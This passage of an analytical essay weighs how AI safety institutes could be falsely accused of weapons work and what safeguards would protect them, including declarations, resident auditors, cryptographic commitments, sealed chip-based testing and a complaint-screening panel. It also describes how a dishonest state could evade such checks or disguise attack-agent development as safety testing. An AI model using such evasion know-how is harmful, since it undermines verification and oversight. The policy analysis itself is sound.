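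An accuser would begin with the undisputed facts that the institute obtains unreleased models from American companies, has their cyber filters switched off, and has made chatbots explain how to produce anthrax. They would then point to its interim director from GCHQ in 2026, its partnership with a defence laboratory, and its office in San Francisco. They would note that in 2025 the institute declined to describe its work on dual-use science, and ask what it was hiding. They would cite the plan to push cyber agents to the limit of their abilities as proof that the institute improves weapons, and the tests of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek as proof that it was studying foreign targets. They would call the July 2026 accident a field trial.

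A newspaper could confirm the fact in each statement, but the purpose the accuser attached to those facts would be false.

If pressed, the accuser could then make a smaller request that a reasonable diplomat might support, asking Britain to give the models, the test questions and the full transcripts to an international inquiry. Britain would have to refuse part of the request even if it had nothing to hide, because the questions and transcripts would include working methods for getting weapons advice out of models still in use, and the models would belong to companies that had lent them under contract. The accuser could present the refusal as an admission of guilt.

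An undecided government could judge the accusation by asking what a weapons programme would do differently. A weapons programme would keep the flaws it found secret so that it could use them, whereas the British team reports them to developers, who can confirm that they received the reports and fixed the problems. It would prepare attacks on particular networks in particular countries, not on simulated ones. It would pass its improved agents to military or intelligence units that carry out attacks, so records of who received them would matter more than the director's former job.

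The institute's links with the security services make that last point harder to settle. It says it shares findings with national security partners. GCHQ both defends networks and breaks into them, and a finding about how well a model attacks networks is useful for both. An outsider could fairly ask whether any of the institute's results has ever helped a British cyberattack, and the public record of its work does not contain the answer.

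## How AI safety institutes could be protected, and what protection would cost

An institute accused of weapons work needs evidence it created before the accusation, because anything it produces afterwards will look like a defence. Several of the protections that researchers and diplomats have proposed would create such evidence. Others set rules for who may complain and who decides whether a complaint goes further. Most come from arms control or from papers about AI treaties that no government has signed, so their value for AI institutes is largely untested.

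### Declaring the work before anybody asks

The cheapest protection is a yearly public declaration of an institute's legal mandate, its budget by source, the number of staff on loan from defence and intelligence agencies, the kinds of dangerous capability it tests for, and who receives its findings. The British institute already publishes much of this, but too little about the recipients for outsiders to tell whether the findings ever reach a unit that carries out attacks.

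*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) goes further. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft agreement of 2025. He lists 28 ways to check whether organisations are obeying limits on AI research, including making them file research plans with an international authority before work starts. If banned work then turns up, either the authority misjudged the plan or somebody evaded the filing system, which is itself a flagrant breach. Filing would also help an honest institute, because an accuser could hardly call a filed project hidden. The institute could file a notice without waiting for permission, so a hostile government with a seat on the authority could not delay the tests.

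Scher also suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way. He admits that this would not stop a highly competent cheat, but it costs almost nothing, and each signatory would have a personal reason to ask questions.

In the biological cases, omissions from declarations have mattered as much as their contents. Visitors could check the Lugar Center against the figures in Georgia's return for 2017, while one of Russia's better complaints was that projects were missing from the American and Ukrainian returns. An institute with secret work could therefore declare, for instance, that a tenth of its budget pays for work it won't describe and that three named departments see the results. An accuser would quote that line immediately, but an undecided government would already have read it in the institute's own declaration.

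Filing plans has a drawback that a simple declaration avoids. Scher notes that it is hard to predict where research will lead. A team might file a plan to measure an agent's hacking ability and end up making the agent better at hacking, and the institute would then have to amend its filing or be in breach.

### Money from somewhere other than a defence ministry

Russia began its case against the Ukrainian laboratories with the fact that a foreign defence ministry funded them. Pooled funding would remove that basis for accusing an AI safety institute. Several governments would pay into a common fund, and the fund, rather than a foreign defence ministry, would support an institute in a smaller country. Britain and the United States would gain little from this because they pay for their own institutes.

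The biological precedent for pooled funding is discouraging. The Ukrainian laboratories also received European money, yet Russia presented the programme as American. An accuser can still single out the defence money in a pool that includes some. If all the funders were American allies, the pool would look like an alliance project.

Governments also find common funds hard to set up. The working group on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has spent part of 2026 arguing about a trust fund for peaceful cooperation. CBW Events reports that in August the Netherlands wanted the European Union, which is not a member of the treaty, to be able to contribute, and doubted that the Netherlands itself would give money otherwise. Only the United States opposed settling the text in favour of outside donors. India recalled that the original plan was to charge every member a share, and that negotiators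 switched to voluntary contributions to get agreement.

Even if a fund worked, governments could still disagree about what its money was for. *BWC Article X* (2025), a study of the treaty's promise of peaceful cooperation, points out that each member decides for itself what complying with that promise means, so one government can treat a grant as assistance that another considers cover for weapons work.

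A simpler rule might achieve most of the benefit. An institute in a small country could refuse defence money for its biological and cyber tests and accept it only for listed projects, such as protecting government networks. It would lose some funding and perhaps access to secure military computers, but it could name a single funder when asked who paid for a test.

### Visitors who stay

Under a standing arrangement, experts from countries with no stake in the dispute would work at the institute for months at a time, whereas the visit to the Lugar Center lasted two days. They could open any project file on any day they chose.

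The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher cites this as a precedent and proposes resident auditors in the organisations most likely to do banned AI work. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China supply the auditors. An institute accused by one of those two powers would do better with auditors from a third country such as Brazil, India or Kenya.

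At an AI institute, auditors would look at who logged in, which agents the staff gave extra training, and where the results went. Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal tools for checking compliance did not yet exist, but that inspectors inside data centres could often take their place.

The main drawback of allowing visits is what visitors could learn. Someone who reads the test files learns how to get weapons recipes out of chatbots that millions of people still use, and some visitors might work for a foreign intelligence service. The companies that lend their models would also have to consent. Visitors could see logs and summaries instead of the prompts, but then they would have to trust the institute about what the prompts contain, which matters most.

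Compulsory visits would also take a long time to arrange. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, agreed on its model text for inspections 13 years after its founding. A few institutes could start a voluntary scheme within a year or two.

### Records that an institute can prove later

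An institute cannot safely publish its prompts, so it needs a way to lock in its records now and show them to a few people later. Cryptographic commitments are a standard tool for this.

Before a series of tests, the institute would record the plan, the prompts and the model's version in a file. A program would turn that file and a long random number into a short string of characters, called a commitment, which the institute would publish with the date. If somebody later accused the institute, it would give the file and the random number to a panel, which would run the program again and compare the result with the published string.

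*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) names the two properties that make this work. The string reveals nothing about the file ("hiding"), and nobody can later produce a different file that matches it ("binding"). If the British institute had published such a string before its cyber tests of July 2026, it could show a panel that it had planned a test, in which agents went wrong, rather than writing the plan afterwards to disguise a field trial.

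A commitment proves that a file has not changed, but not that it is true or complete. An institute could commit to ten plans and later open only the nine harmless ones. Numbering every entry in a public list would expose the gap. An experiment that nobody recorded would leave no gap, so the record needs to be compared with something outside it. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes signed records that tie each result to the code, the machine and the computing time used, so that a result with no computing behind it stands out. The same comparison would work in reverse. If a cloud company's bills showed far more computing than the recorded tests explained, an auditor could ask what the rest was used for.

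In the audit procedure that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines, the company sees the test data before it commits to a model, so it could tailor the model to the test. To avoid a similar problem, an institute should commit to its plan before it sees any results.

A second tool would help with the models and prompts that an institute could not hand over to an international inquiry. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a panel to check a test without receiving the model or the prompts. The test runs in a secure area on a computer chip, which encrypts everything in its memory and signs a description of the software it is running. The model's owner and the tester both check that description, then send their encrypted material to the secure area. The test produces a result without either side seeing the other's secrets.

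Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context, and AVERI, a non-profit, ran unpublished questions on subjects including biological weapons and cyberattacks. A 2024 pilot with the British institute and Anthropic had used only an old public model and five sample questions. The secure hardware slows the work by less than 5 per cent, and the main burden is legal agreements and code review.

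The pilot's method is weak protection against a hostile accuser because it assumes that the cloud provider and the chip makers won't collude. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to verify the chip's signature, and the processors came from Intel and NVIDIA, which are also American. AVERI also accepted that part of Google's code was closed to inspection. A Singaporean official might reasonably be satisfied with this arrangement, but a Chinese official probably would not be.

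Most of the other tools for checking AI agreements are less advanced.

| Tool | What it could show about an institute | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dated commitments to plans and results | Nobody rewrote them after the accusation | Standard cryptography, rarely applied to safety tests |
| Sealed testing on secure chips | A named model received a fixed set of questions | Piloted |
| Recorder on all of a data centre's outside links | What left over the network | Design only |
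| Meters inside chips, proof of training | How much computing went into which model | Research and development |
| Whistleblower channels, staff interviews | Work that the records omit | Ready to use |

The recorder would suit an institute accused of passing improved agents to the military, because it would reveal results sent out over the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) requires that both sides be able to trust or monitor the device. The recorder would not directly prevent secret work inside, and catching hidden communication devices would take separate physical monitoring.

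The last two rows reflect a broader pattern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by feasibility and finds that the ones treaties most need are still in development. In the RAND study *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect determined governments to get around chip-based checks until research on them advances, but consider whistleblower programmes ready now. The checks they describe are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. An institute that tests finished models usually needs far fewer, so even perfected checks might miss its work.

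Better records would have helped Ukraine less than one might expect, because cryptography cannot settle what a genuine document means. They would have helped more with the destroyed cultures. A dated cryptographic commitment to each laboratory's full inventory, made years earlier, would at least have shown that Ukraine had not invented its list after the invasion.

### A threshold, a panel and a penalty

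MIRI's draft treaty allows inspections based on "credible information" but doesn't define the phrase. An agreement could instead list the signs that separate an attack programme from a safety test, such as flaws that the institute never reported to developers, rehearsals against a real foreign network, or improved agents in the hands of a military unit. A complaint would have to offer evidence of at least one. Secret work, intelligence links and dangerous test material would not be enough to justify an inspection. The drawback is that a cheat could use the list to avoid detection.

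Most treaties also expect members to ask questions first. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member whose doubts remain 60 days after requesting clarification can ask for a special session of all members. MIRI's draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. Such steps are easily neglected. Open Nuclear Network (2024) found that the clarification procedure in the nuclear test ban treaty had received far less attention than the treaty's monitoring stations and inspections.

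After the questions, a screening panel could decide which complaints deserve an investigation. Suppose, with invented figures, that five experts from uninvolved countries vote independently on each of 100 complaints, of which 80 are false and 20 are true. Each expert finds a false complaint credible 30 per cent of the time and a true one only 60 per cent of the time, because evidence of a secret project is usually thin. If a complaint needs at least three votes, a false one has a 16 per cent chance of passing and a true one a 68 per cent chance.

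| Votes needed | False complaints stopped (of 80) | True complaints lost (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0 |
| 2 | 42 | 2 |
| 3 | 67 | 6 |
| 4 | 78 | 13 |
| 5 | 80 | 18 |

Requiring three votes instead of two stops 25 more false complaints but also blocks four or five more true ones. Three votes is therefore better only if missing a real weapons project is less than about five times as bad as a needless investigation. A short inspection of an innocent institute exposes some secrets and causes some embarrassment, but a missed project to automate attacks could do far more harm, so two votes looks like the better rule. One vote would be better if a missed project were more than about 19 times as bad as a needless investigation.

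The figures overstate how well the panel would work, because they treat all accusers alike. A panel that judges only the quality of the file favours states with more resources to prepare one. A large state with a practised propaganda service can make a false complaint look convincing. If each expert believed its false complaints half the time, the two-vote rule would stop only 15 of 80. A small state with a true complaint but no satellites or spies might convince each expert only 40 per cent of the time, and a three-vote rule would then reject 14 of 20 true complaints.

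Real panels would also hear very few cases. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts one allegation of serious secret cheating under the three American treaties with Moscow that had extensive inspections, along with several minor or tenuous Russian complaints. Under the BWC, only one formal complaint has gone to the Security Council in half a century. A panel that rejected a true complaint might never receive another, which is one more reason to keep the bar for accepting complaints low.

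A penalty could discourage the false complaints that a low bar lets through. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state that abuses the right to request an inspection can be made to pay some of its cost. The articles on inspections and disputes in MIRI's draft set no penalty for such abuse. Punishing bad faith requires proof of what a government believed, and the threat would deter small honest states more than large dishonest ones. Punishing conduct that anyone can observe would be safer. Examples include refusing to supply readable documents, as Russia did in June 2022, and repeating a charge without addressing the reply. A member that did either could lose the right to complain for a few years.

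### A body that can decide without the parties' consent

If the accused country refuses an inspection, someone else has to order it. In MIRI's draft agreement, that is an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus. Once the council orders an inspection, the accused country must open the site within 24 hours, and both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. The council could order an inspection over British or Australian objections, but the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own institute. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think no agreement would work without both powers.

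FDD (2024), a hawkish Washington think tank, reports that members of the chemical weapons organisation voted Russia off its 41-seat Executive Council in 2023 and elected Ukraine. It credits Western unity and rules that let strong majorities overcome obstruction. A Russian diplomat could cite that explanation as proof that the organisation is partisan. The organisation's staff also have limited freedom, since its director-general cannot ask to look into a suspicious site on his own authority (FDD, 2021).

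Majority rule can also harm an honest institute. If a hostile majority voted to inspect a British institute, it would have to admit inspectors it distrusted to a site that held its prompts and borrowed models. Sealed testing and commitments would limit the damage, so a government should want those tools working before it accepts an inspection body that decides by majority vote.

### When the safety label is false

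Every protection described so far would also help a government that was lying. It could use a declaration as a cover story and cite a clean report from visitors as proof of innocence. A commitment would hide a forbidden experiment as well as a harmless one, and a screening panel would turn away some of the people who had noticed real violations.

Being labeled a safety evaluation could be valuable under the draft treaty, because its exception for such evaluations could let a project exceed the limit of 10^24 operations on training runs. Runs below 10^22 operations don't have to be reported. A project to build a better attacker could therefore apply for the exception or stay small enough not to need it. Scher notes that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models took less computing than eight high-end chips provide, an amount he considers effectively undetectable.

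That last fact partly weakens the objection, since a government determined to cheat could do so in an ordinary office without any institute. But an institute offers things the office lacks, including unreleased models with their filters switched off, skilled attackers on staff, and a lawful reason to have both. The danger is greatest where an institute has the best access to models, which is also where its safety work is most useful.

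Protection should therefore cover recorded projects, not the institute as a whole. A project would lose its exemption if the institute didn't report the flaws it found to the developers within a fixed time, or refused to open the project's file to the panel. Staff would also need a way to report misconduct. Scher points to the American financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty adds asylum for informants and their families. Baker and colleagues warn that the success of such programmes depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, so they would be less likely to expose a small, carefully chosen team. An accuser could also recruit or invent an informant, a risk illustrated by Igor Giorgadze's reliance on unnamed friends in Georgia.

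Resident auditors, numbered records and whistleblower channels are a small burden on an honest institute and a much larger one on a dishonest institute. A strict screening panel and heavy penalties for complainants help a dishonest institute, because they discourage people from reporting a real weapons programme. If negotiators can adopt only some of the measures, they should start with the auditors, records and whistleblower channels.

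### Accusers that no panel can stop

Declarations, auditors and provable records are meant to give undecided governments something better to judge by than two rival accounts. Cleaner funding also helps with these governments, mostly by removing an easy argument against the institutes. Only the threshold, the panel and the penalty constrain the accuser, and only if it wants something from the agreement that it could lose.

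These protections would not stop a permanent member of the Security Council from taking its accusation to the Council. An AI panel's rejection would not bind the Council, and the accuser could bypass the AI agreement by alleging a breach of the BWC. Losing a vote elsewhere does not seem to deter Russia much either. After it lost its seat on the chemical weapons council in 2023, it kept accusing Ukraine and the United States at the UN every autumn. Britain and the United States could probably veto an investigation of their own institutes, but a veto would make the institutes look guilty.

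Australia and Georgia have no veto on the Security Council. If one of their institutes were accused, its government would have to persuade the Council's ten elected members, whose abstentions defeated Russia's draft resolution in 2022. Evidence prepared years earlier would help persuade them.
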